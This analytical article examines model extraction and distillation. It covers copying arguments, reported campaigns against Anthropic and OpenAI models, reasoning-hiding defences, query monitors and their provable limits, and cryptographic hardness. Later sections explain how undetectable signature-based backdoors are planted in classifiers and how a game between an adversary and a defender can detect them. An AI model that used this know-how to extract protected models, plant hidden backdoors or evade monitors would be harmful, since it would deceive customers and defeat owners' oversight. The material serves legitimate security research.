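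The attacker may also pick the wrong base. If the interface reveals logits, the attacker could check the choice by comparing the subspace that contains the victim's outputs with the corresponding subspace for each public candidate. This works only if fine-tuning did not change the last layer. Otherwise the attacker has to try several bases and see which produces the best copy, and the results for adapters suggest that a poor choice can make extraction much harder.

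Even a public relative with nearly the same weights as the target doesn't guarantee extraction, because the remaining difference can still be hard to find. For example, two pseudorandom function (PRF) networks with the same design but different keys have identical weights except where the keys are stored. An attacker who has one of them knows almost every weight of the other, but can't predict its output any better than before.

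## Whether a model that could be trained can be copied

No efficient training procedure could have found a pseudorandom function (PRF) from examples. Somebody had to write its key into the network. The models that customers pay for did come out of training, and this suggests a general argument that an attacker can copy them:

1. A useful model predicts something about natural inputs, such as what a photograph shows or which change to a program will fix a bug.
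2. An efficient training procedure found the model from examples.
3. An attacker can collect similar inputs and have the victim label them.
4. So the same procedure, run on the victim's labels, should give the attacker a copy with similar task accuracy.

The argument doesn't require counting linear regions or measuring logit rank. It isn't a proof, and some of its steps are much safer than others.

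### Where the argument can fail

The claim about usefulness is the safest, because few customers outside cryptography would pay for outputs that look random to them. A useful model may still behave pseudorandomly on some rare inputs, but a copy that doesn't reproduce this behavior can be just as good at the task. The argument therefore holds for task accuracy but not for functional equivalence.

The owner was able to train the model, but an attacker may not be able to do the same. Training may have taken a billion labelled photographs or months on a large cluster, and the attacker may not know the training procedure. That procedure could also depend on secret starting weights, as an owner could arrange with the contrived networks of Abbe and Sandon.

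Large language models raise a further difficulty for an attacker, because their owners train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacker therefore has no fixed set of labelled examples to rebuild. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open OLMo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

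How easily an attacker can collect similar inputs depends on the task. Hospital records, for example, are harder to find than photographs of birds. The interface may also return less information than the owner had. This seems to matter little for image classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues found that copies trained on only the victim's five highest probabilities were about as accurate as copies trained on all 1,000. It could matter more for a language model that reasons at length before answering, since the interface may show the answer but hide most of the reasoning.

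The last step, from the victim's labels to a good copy, is where a proof would be needed. Let f be the victim, g the copy and y the true label of an input x. Then

$$\Pr[g(x)\ne y] \le \Pr[g(x)\ne f(x)] + \Pr[f(x)\ne y].$$

If the victim is wrong on 5% of inputs and the copy disagrees with the victim on 7%, the copy is wrong on at most 12%. This bound always holds, but it helps the attacker only if training on the victim's labels makes the disagreement small. The owner's success in training the victim doesn't guarantee a small disagreement, because the owner trained on the original labels y and the attacker trains on the victim's labels f(x).

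A contrived example shows that the difference can make the owner's training method fail for an attacker. Suppose the task is to predict the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions in a random 100-bit string. The owner has correct labels and finds the set by Gaussian elimination. The owner then releases a model that uses a PRF to select 10% of inputs and deliberately answers them incorrectly. Customers still get the right answer 90% of the time, but Gaussian elimination fails on the model's answers because the errors turn the task into the noisy parity problem.

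This attacker could still copy the model with a different procedure and well-chosen inputs, though not for the reason the argument gives. Flipping one bit of an input changes the true parity exactly when that position is in the secret set. Comparing the victim's answers to the original and flipped inputs shows this correctly when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A majority vote over 51 random inputs for each position makes an error very unlikely, so about 10,000 queries are enough for all 100 positions.

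Ordinary victim models don't scramble their answers, and their labels may even be easier to learn from than the original training labels. Probabilities such as "70% shirt, 25% coat" give a student model more information than the label "shirt" alone. In practice, a shortage of data or computing power is more likely to be the obstacle. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can get and how much computing power is available for training.

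### A victim with a billion photographs

The attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a classifier trained on a billion photographs is a good test of extraction by an attacker with far less data than the owner. The attacker had 1.3 million public images, about one for every 770 the owner had used. The copy trained on all these images came within three percentage points of the victim's top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct label is among a model's first five guesses. But it was only 0.6 points better than a network trained on the public labels.

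The victim's answers therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between the victim and the network the attacker could have trained without those answers. Ten times as many labelled images added about ten points, whichever source the labels came from.

The shortfall is larger when only first guesses count. The best copy trained on the victim's labels for a tenth of the collection, with extra training on the unlabelled images, got 64.5% right. That was two points more than the same method got with public labels, but almost 20 points below the victim's 84.2%.

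A high agreement score may have little to do with copying, because two good classifiers will both be right about most photographs. By the top-five measure, the best copy trained on the full collection agreed with the victim on 96.2% of images. The network trained on public labels, without any of the victim's answers, agreed on 95.1%.

The experiment doesn't refute the argument from training, because the attacker never ran the owner's procedure, which would have required roughly a billion suitable photographs, a billion queries and the computing power to train on the answers. The copies also had a different architecture from the victim, which may explain part of the gap. Querying the victim modestly improved a classifier that was already fairly good after training on public data.

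### Why repeated copies disagree

More data would not necessarily make the copy behave like the victim on every input. In their experiment on clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues used copies that differed from the victim only in the randomness of training. They also measured how often the copies agreed with the victim on images altered to fool the victim.

| Test inputs | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
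|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the victim | 65.3% | 73.6% |
| Uniformly random images | 59.0% | 65.7% |

Agreement was highest in runs that shared both the victim's starting weights and its order of examples. The only remaining differences were small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic, which kept agreement below 94% on ordinary images.

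If two training runs on the same labelled data give different answers for an image, the data and training method don't determine the answer. The attacker can tell which run matches the victim on that image only by querying the victim on it. Further queries would help near the images the attacker submits, but there are too many images that look like static for any attacker to cover them this way.

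The limit applies to copying by training. The kink attacks on small networks avoid it, because they calculate the weights from the victim's answers.

Training did reproduce some of the victim's mistakes. The models in this experiment were right on about 90% of test images, so two of them could agree on a correct label for at most 90%. They agreed on 93%, so they gave the same wrong label on at least 3%.

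A model's skill is easier to copy than its function. The training data largely determine how to tell a shirt from a coat, so any competent training run will learn it, but what the model does with static depends heavily on accidents of the run. This difference hardly matters to a thief who wants a free clothing classifier. It matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original, because agreement on such inputs was only 65 to 74%. The argument from training supports the claim that attackers can copy the skill, but gives no reason to expect that they can copy the function.

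### Campaigns against language models

Companies that sell access to large language models now report that competitors are copying skills this way on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes it sought |
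|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an independent agent, use and coordination of tools |

These are all skills, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone wanted a model that matches Claude on every input. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is consistent with wanting the best available teacher rather than a copy of a particular model.

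DeepSeek's requests for grades go beyond the labelling in the third premise. A student model can attempt a task and have the victim score its attempts, as reinforcement learning requires. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude this way during training, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts, and thinks a small team was probably experimenting.

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign with a different target, the model's protected reasoning, which the interface withholds. The activity began in the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working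 on behalf of Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three developers that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek had used American models to train R1 and V3.

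Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, based on account and network data and in some cases on confirmation from other companies. It didn't publish the data. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons".

The agencies say DeepSeek copied other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The list can't be right as printed, though this doesn't show that the accusation is false.

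These accounts mostly leave out the accused companies' side. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. Anthropic's February post includes no response from the three developers, and the agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no response either. None of the three accounts quotes the Chinese government.

### What the defences achieve

Both companies have since reported large reductions in copying. Anthropic estimated from early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two figures describe the same reduction, which applies to the reasoning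 and not to the ordinary answers.

OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The main result, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), is that attempts to extract protected reasoning in internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would yield 2,000 successes. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI used six AI models as attackers and describes bans of several thousand to tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week.

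These figures measure how much hidden reasoning leaks, not how much worse the copiers' models become. An attacker who loses 90% of the data may keep the most valuable tenth, or may switch to another company's model. OpenAI's test also covers only the attacks its own attackers tried. The training penalty of Kurian and Aysu has the same weakness, because stopping a known attack doesn't establish a minimum effort for the next one.

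OpenAI tested whether the hidden reasoning is worth protecting. It trained students from the same base model on data containing either the teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers can see. O'Shei reports that the students given the exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security work, both after fine-tuning and after a little reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a model's outputs less useful for training students. But the summaries and answers can still be used as training data, and a company can't hide the answers from customers who pay for them.

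The defences also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic explains on a help page that developers using its newest models can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's record of its reasoning, although such editing has legitimate uses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's detectors below 0.1%, but notes that a customer may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

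The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies also subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. But a detector will sometimes flag a legitimate customer, and an answer altered to degrade a student model is likely to mislead that customer too.

### How much copying explains

The evidence that copiers take a great deal of data is stronger than the evidence about what they gain from it. Early research suggested that copies pick up a model's style much more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the copies as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well, the copies were hardly better than the original open models.

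That finding is a poor guide to the recent campaigns. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens of copied text. Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times as much. Student models are also much stronger now, and the copied text may include long stretches of reasoning.

Reasoning ability seems to transfer well when the student model is trained on the teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning a public Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples made with DeepSeek's own model R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the same base model solved 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. In this case copying took less compute than learning the skill independently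 and gave a better result. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had access to all of its reasoning.

Lambert nevertheless doubts that copying from Claude was "a crucial factor" in the Chinese developers' results. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The larger campaigns gathered enough data to improve a model noticeably, since the fine-tuning set for OLMo 3 had only about 20 billion tokens. But using a teacher model's outputs to train a better student is a research problem, and some teachers unexpectedly make their students worse. On this view, access to a strong model mainly gives developers who can't buy enough chips another source of computing power.

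The American agencies reached the opposite conclusion and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that each generation of American models gives Chinese developers gains that they keep. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

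Part of the disagreement is about scope. Lambert was responding to Anthropic's February figures, whereas the agencies cover more companies over a longer period. But neither side has compared a model trained with the copied data to the same model trained without it, which would settle the matter. Only the accused developers could run that experiment at full scale.

A developer that copies nothing would also be hard to find. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation an industry standard and argues that the real offence is getting around the limits of an interface. American developers do it too. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly", and Nvidia trained its Nemotron models in large part on Chinese open models.

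The quality of Chinese open models is consistent with either account. Johnson describes Moonshot's Kimi as one of several that perform well enough for many users and cost little or nothing. We would expect this if Moonshot were copying skills from American models, but also if it were a capable developer working mostly on its own. Benchmark scores don't settle the question. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the American companies than they are. The scores also measure task accuracy, not whether Kimi behaves like Claude on any particular input.

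A student model can outperform its teacher, and a company that depends on distillation need not depend on it forever. These are reasons to doubt a suggestion by the investor Kevin Xu, relayed in *The distillation panic*, that Chinese companies which depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of that to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

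## Whether a hardness assumption can protect a useful model

A hardness assumption sets a minimum on the effort needed to break a cipher. The defences companies use in 2026 set no such minimum for extracting a deployed model. A theorem could set one only if it described the attacker and the victim model much more realistically than existing hardness proofs do.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

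Let P be the distribution of models that the owner's training procedure produces, and D the distribution of customers' inputs. Let z be everything the attacker has before the first query, such as a public relative of the victim, unlabelled data and knowledge of the architecture. Write $A^f(z)$ for the copy that an attacker A builds from z and from queries to the victim f. A meaningful guarantee would state that for every efficient A,

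$$\Pr_{f\sim P\mid z,\; x\sim D}\left[A^f(z)(x) = f(x)\right] \le b(z) + \gamma,$$

where b(z) is the best agreement an efficient attacker could reach without any queries, and γ is small.

Because f is drawn from P, this is a statement about trained weights. Conditioning on z accounts for public relatives by leaving only the models the owner could plausibly have trained from that starting point. Approximate copies count because the probability is taken over D. The attacker may choose every query. A version for task accuracy would replace f(x) with the true label.

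The baseline b(z) accounts for the possibility that an attacker trains a good model independently, which no theorem can prevent. In the attack on the billion-photograph classifier, a network trained without the victim's answers reached 95% top-five agreement, nearly as high as the best copy. Any guarantee that attackers would stay below 60% agreement would therefore have failed even without queries. The attacks were consistent with a guarantee that queries add at most two percentage points, but nobody has proved that bound for attackers with more images.

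Tests of a defence, like theorems about it, need to specify the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so evaluations that leave the attacker unspecified can overestimate the defence.

Researchers still offer worst-case hardness as protection. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), a paper on checking a model for bias from outside, has an NP-hardness theorem under the heading "Protection against Model Extraction". The theorem is about deciding whether some B queries from an allowed list are enough to tell apart every pair of models in a finite list of candidates. Finding the smallest such set of queries is NP-hard, but an attacker doesn't need the smallest set. Repeatedly choosing the query that separates the most remaining pairs gives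 a set that is larger by at most a logarithmic factor, which for 1,000 candidates means at most about 14 times the minimum.

### If trained models were hard to copy on average

Most results in this area use cryptography to show that something is hard to learn. *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) does the reverse and builds ciphers from functions that are hard to learn.

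Blum and colleagues needed average-case hardness to build ciphers from functions that are hard to learn. A learning algorithm might succeed on every function in a class when the number of inputs is even, and on all but a few when it is odd. It would not meet the worst-case definition of learning, but it would break nearly every cipher built from that class. Blum and colleagues therefore draw the function from one fixed distribution and the inputs from another, much as the guarantee above does.

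In their cipher, two people share a secret function f that outputs 0 and 1 about equally often. To send a bit, the sender draws random inputs until f outputs that bit on one of them, then transmits that input. The receiver decrypts it by computing f. An eavesdropper who could read these messages better than chance would be predicting f on fresh inputs. So if no efficient learner can predict f even slightly better than guessing, the cipher is secure. If this holds even when the learner can choose inputs and see f's outputs on them, the cipher is also secure against an eavesdropper who can have other messages decrypted.

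Now let f be a trained model that tells cats from dogs. The sender would transmit a photograph of a cat for each 1 and a photograph of a dog for each 0, and anyone who looked at the photographs could read the message. Customers value this model because its labels match something that other people and other models can also recognise, which is exactly what makes it a bad cipher. (A decryption service is both useful and hard to learn, but its owner gets it from a key, not from training.)

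A weaker kind of hardness is more plausible for trained models. Perhaps attackers can easily reach 93% agreement with the victim model, but no efficient attacker can come close to 100%. Blum and colleagues show that this would also have cryptographic consequences, because it would give a one-way function. The function takes the random bits used in training, along with some random inputs, and outputs those inputs with the trained model's labels. Inverting it means finding training bits that produce a model with the same labels on those inputs. Given enough labels, any such model is almost certainly close to the victim, so anyone who could invert the function efficiently could also copy the model efficiently.

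The number of labels needed for an error of at most 1/q is about

$$q\,(\ln|F| + \ln q),$$

where |F| is the number of possible models. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights and an error of 1%, this comes to about 1.1 trillion. With fewer labels, an attacker may simply lack information. With more, only the cost of computation stands in the way.

So nobody can prove this kind of hardness for efficiently trained models without also proving that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP. An owner who wants a theorem has to rely on an unproven assumption. The owner could assume that no efficient attacker can copy a certain kind of trained classifier to 99% agreement, and nothing described so far rules that out. But cryptographers trust an assumption after years of failed attacks on a precisely stated problem, and nobody has a precise description of the distribution of trained weights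 for them to attack. The assumption would also protect only the details in which two competent classifiers differ, so a thief could still copy the model's skill at its task.

For parities with noisy labels, hardness in the worst case does imply hardness on average, because a learner that handles most parities can be used to learn any of them. To learn the parity over a particular set S of input positions, we pick a random set T and flip the label of each example whose parity over T is odd. The new labels follow the parity over the positions that lie in exactly one of S and T, which form a uniformly random set. The learner can predict these labels, and undoing the flips gives predictions for S.

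A similar theorem for trained networks would need a way to make any network look like a typical trained one. Daniely and Vardi's rescaling does something like this for random weights, but the inputs then fit the weights unusually well. Nobody seems to have found such a method for trained weights.

Average-case hardness may also disappear when the attacker chooses the queries. In the published version of their paper, Blum and colleagues describe a function defined by two secret sets of input positions, A and B. The function combines the parity of the bits in A with the majority of the bits in B. With 1,024 input bits, each set has 10 positions. They believed that predicting this function even slightly better than chance from random examples would require "profoundly new ideas".

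An attacker who can choose queries can take a random input and flip one bit at a time. Flipping a bit in set A always changes the output, flipping one in set B changes it about a quarter of the time, and flipping any other bit never changes it. Repeating this for fifty random inputs, which takes about 51,000 queries in total, is enough to identify both sets with near certainty.

### Planting a pseudorandom function

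Since training doesn't supply the hardness, an owner could add it deliberately. Let f be an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, R a large set of inputs, and $F_K$ a pseudorandom function (PRF) with secret key K. The owner deploys

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} F_K(x) & \text{if } x \in R,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Functionally equivalent extraction of g is infeasible for nearly every key. Anyone who knows f and can query the PRF can answer any query to g, so an efficient attack on g would yield an efficient way to learn the PRF. This holds even when the attacker chooses the queries and already has a perfect copy of f, so publicly available related models don't weaken the guarantee.

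But the PRF protects the model only on inputs in R. Let ρ be the share of customers' inputs that fall in R. A copy that matches f outside R and guesses inside it agrees with g on a fraction 1 − ρ/2 of inputs, which is 99.5% when ρ = 1%. To limit attackers to 90% agreement, the owner would have to set ρ to 20%, and a fifth of customers' inputs would then get effectively random answers.

This is a bad trade for the owner. Suppose f is always right. With ρ = 20%, g is wrong on 10% of customers' inputs, while a thief who manages to copy f is right on all of them and so has the better model. For every percentage point by which the PRF lowers the thief's fidelity, it also lowers customers' accuracy by a point.

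The planted errors might still interfere with the attacker's training, as they did in the contrived parity example, but the owner can't rely on this because ordinary classifiers usually tolerate some random errors in their training labels. If customers never send inputs from R, the planted errors neither harm them nor reduce the copy's fidelity or accuracy.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied planted behaviour as a threat to customers. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier, and the company hides a backdoor in it. A slight change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, then gets the loan approved.

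One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier changes its output when certain low-order bits of the input contain a valid signature of the rest of the input. Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce such inputs. Someone without the key cannot efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if they can query both.

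A cryptographically undetectable change to a model, such as a backdoor, cannot make the model noticeably harder to copy. Suppose an efficient attack copied honestly trained models with 95% fidelity but usually failed on backdoored ones. Anyone could then detect the backdoor by running the attack and comparing the copy with the original on a few hundred fresh inputs.

The same reasoning applies to stronger constructions. Under an assumption about lattices, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor in certain networks built on random features, even from someone who has the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs, so they can't hinder even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

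A backdoor could help an owner recognise stolen weights. Weights copied from the owner's server would still contain it, and a signature-based backdoor persists through further training by gradient descent. But a model trained on the original's answers would almost certainly lack the backdoor, since the attacker never sees a validly signed input.

Imitation can even serve as a defence against backdoors. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse a game in which an adversary is given a function f and a random input, the trigger. The adversary must produce a function that differs from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. A defender then receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which.

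If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can win by training copies of the function. Suppose the algorithm needs 200 examples and ε is 0.001. A sample then has about an 18% chance of containing an altered input, so most copies learn only the original behaviour. The defender trains several copies on fresh samples and compares their majority vote on the suspicious input with the function's answer. A copy of g would lose the planted PRF for the same reason, because the planted behaviour is rare.

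The theorem's contrapositive is that if nobody can efficiently defend a class of functions against backdoors, nobody can efficiently learn that class. Christiano and colleagues prove that general polynomial-size circuits cannot be efficiently defended, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike. This is again worst-case hardness, since the function in the proof is an obfuscated PRF, which the adversary alters at a single input.

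An owner can't infer anything about copying from successful backdoor detection either. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can detect a backdoor without any learning, by checking how deep in the tree the input ends up. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more at most 0.1% of the time, so an input that does is suspicious.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

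A language model's last layer restricts the orders in which it can rank tokens. In the small example used earlier, the four logits were (a, b, a + b, a − b). The first token can never rank highest, because b would have to be both negative (for a > a + b) and positive (for a > a − b). Excluding ties, only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur.

A large model can produce such a tiny fraction of all possible token rankings that a full ranking from one model is almost never one that another could produce. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying a model by the set of rankings it can produce. If somebody publishes what they say are a company's leaked weights, anyone with rankings from the company's interface can use linear programs to check whether those weights could have produced them.

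To forge the signature, an attacker would have to construct a last layer that allows a given set of rankings. This is NP-hard even when hidden states have only two dimensions. But the proof shows only worst-case hardness, using artificial lists of rankings, and Finlayson and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the average-case hardness is unknown.

They also tried to forge signatures for a random 128 × 64 matrix by gradient descent. Attempts to fit more than 50 rankings generally failed. Three of five attempts to fit 48 rankings succeeded, but none of the three forged matrices allowed any of 2,000 further rankings from the target.

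Someone who wants a working copy has no reason to forge the signature. A distilled model has its own last layer and its own rankings, and a thief who has the real weights can remove the signature with a single training step. In a test on a small Pythia model, one step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made all 100 tested rankings impossible.

Forging a model's signature exactly can be hard even when an attacker can approximate the matrix behind it. Full rankings reveal how tokens' scores vary together, which lets an attacker estimate the last layer's output subspace. The estimate improved with more rankings but remained far too rough to reproduce the signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning only the top of the ranking, with a length equal to the model's width. This still distinguishes the model from others and reveals much less about its weights, but it doesn't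 serve customers who need the full ranking.

### Monitoring queries

Many hardness theorems cover only learners that receive random examples. A model's owner could try to impose a similar limit on attackers by monitoring their queries and cutting off anyone whose queries look unusual.

Karchmer examined this idea in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). A monitor is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reverse-engineer the model. A monitor with both properties would turn average-case hardness of learning from random examples into provable security against extraction. Attackers could still choose their queries, but only those that look ordinary would get past the monitor.

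*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes decision trees as efficiently learnable from chosen queries but probably hard to learn from random examples. They are therefore a natural test, since a monitor would have something to protect. Karchmer proves that, for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute, no efficient monitor that meets even a basic form of completeness can be sound.

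The theorem assumes that learning parity with noise is subexponentially hard, meaning that even some algorithms whose running time grows faster than any polynomial cannot solve it. An owner who relies on this assumption must therefore also accept that these monitors fail.

The result covers decision trees and monitors that use only the queries. It doesn't show that every monitor of a neural network fails, and it doesn't apply to defences that also use account and network data, as Anthropic's do.

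Even a perfect monitor protects a useful trained model only if ordinary-looking queries are not enough to copy it, and for many tasks they probably are enough. The attack on the house-number classifier, for example, used only 250 ordinary photographs as queries. A monitor that accepts photographs of house numbers from honest customers has to accept them from this attacker too.

### Withholding information

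Some guarantees hold regardless of the attacker's computing power, because the interface reveals too little information for an exact copy. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) alters an image classifier's confidence scores in a way that attackers can't undo.

The owner keeps a list of earlier answers for each top label. If a new answer differs from one on the list by no more than a set limit, the customer receives the listed answer. Otherwise the customer receives the true answer, which the owner adds to the list. Suppose the list contains the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the true scores for a new image are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The total difference is 0.4, so if the limit is 1.0, the customer sees 70% confidence where the model computed 50%, although the top label stays the same.

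Many true answers lead to the same reply, so no method can recover them exactly, even with unlimited computing power and repeated queries. If h is the average uncertainty that remains about each score, measured as entropy, the mean squared error of any reconstruction is at least

$$\frac{e^{2h}}{2\pi e}$$

per score. For example, if a reply leaves a score equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 0.1, the bound gives a typical error of at least 0.024. The best guess, the middle of the interval, has a typical error of 0.029. (Scores always add up to 1, so one has to leave out one of them for the bound to be greater than zero.)

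This limits how well an attacker can recover the scores, but not how good a copy the attacker can train. An attacker can always ignore the scores and train on the labels, which are exact. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy among the attacks the researchers tried.

| Dataset | Victim | Copy from exact scores | Copy from labels only | Copy from ModelGuard's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
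| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |

ModelGuard protected the victim model about as well as returning labels alone did, while distorting the scores at most half as much. The distortion still hurts customers who rely on accurate confidence scores, for example to decide which cases a person should review.

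*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting a language model's answers so that they are less useful for training. In tests, this reduced the accuracy of student models trained on the rewritten answers by up to 61.3%. The result is experimental and applies to particular students, and it gives no lower bound for an attacker who finds a way to clean up the text.

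### Trading accuracy for privacy

Statistical methods can partly determine how much an owner must distort a model's answers to spoil a copy. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) define a defence's utility loss as the average squared error it adds to honest customers' answers, and its privacy level as the error of the best attacker's copy for the least favourable victim model in a given class. Neither definition limits the attacker's computing power.

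The first theorem concerns attackers who use nearest neighbours, a method that answers a new input by averaging the replies to the most similar queries. Against these attackers, the privacy level can be at most on the order of the utility loss. The attacker's copy reproduces the interface's replies, so its error is about the same as that of the answers customers receive, plus a small amount because the queries don't match the new input exactly.

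In one example, the victim model has two inputs and an output that changes at a limited rate, the attacker has 10,000 queries, and the utility loss is 0.01. Leaving out constants, the copy's squared error is at most about 0.0001 without a defence. Adding independent noise to each answer raises the error to only about 0.001, because the attacker can average much of the noise away. Shifting every answer by the same 0.1 raises it to 0.01, the most that any defence can achieve here. But the customers' answers are then exactly as wrong as the copy's, and an attacker who has a few correct answers from elsewhere could estimate and remove the shift.

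Correlated noise is harder to average away than independent noise, whatever method the attacker uses. If the correlation between two answers falls as d^(−0.1), where d is the distance between them in the sequence, the copy's error in this example rises from about 0.001 to 0.005, which is still smaller than the error the owner imposes on customers.

An owner who knows the attacker's method can protect the model much better. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who fits polynomials and selects the degree by a standard criterion. They add small errors that make a polynomial of much too high a degree look like the best fit. With normally distributed inputs and 10,000 queries, the copy's error can be around 1,400 times the utility loss, again leaving out constants. But this protection depends on the attacker using that method, and the attacker can choose a different one.

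Most of these theorems assume that attackers and honest customers draw their inputs from the same distribution. This is reasonable when the attacker wants to copy a skill, and it means the owner can do little to mislead attackers without also misleading customers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) had already suggested that preventing extraction might require giving up accuracy.

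### Raising the cost of each query

An owner can make a model's answers take more computation to obtain without changing the answers. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the server sends the customer a puzzle before it releases each answer. The customer has to find a string that makes a hash function's output begin with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can verify the solution by computing one hash.

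The difficulty of each puzzle depends on how much the customer's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data and checks how much they disagree about each query. When they disagree, the answer reveals more, and the customer's next puzzles become harder. In experiments with eight attacks on four datasets, the puzzles multiplied attackers' computation by up to 100 and regular users' by at most about two.

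If the hash function has no shortcut, the expected number of attempts per puzzle is guaranteed. The difference in difficulty between attackers' and customers' puzzles has only been observed in experiments, and an attacker whose inputs resemble ordinary customers' would receive puzzles no harder than theirs.

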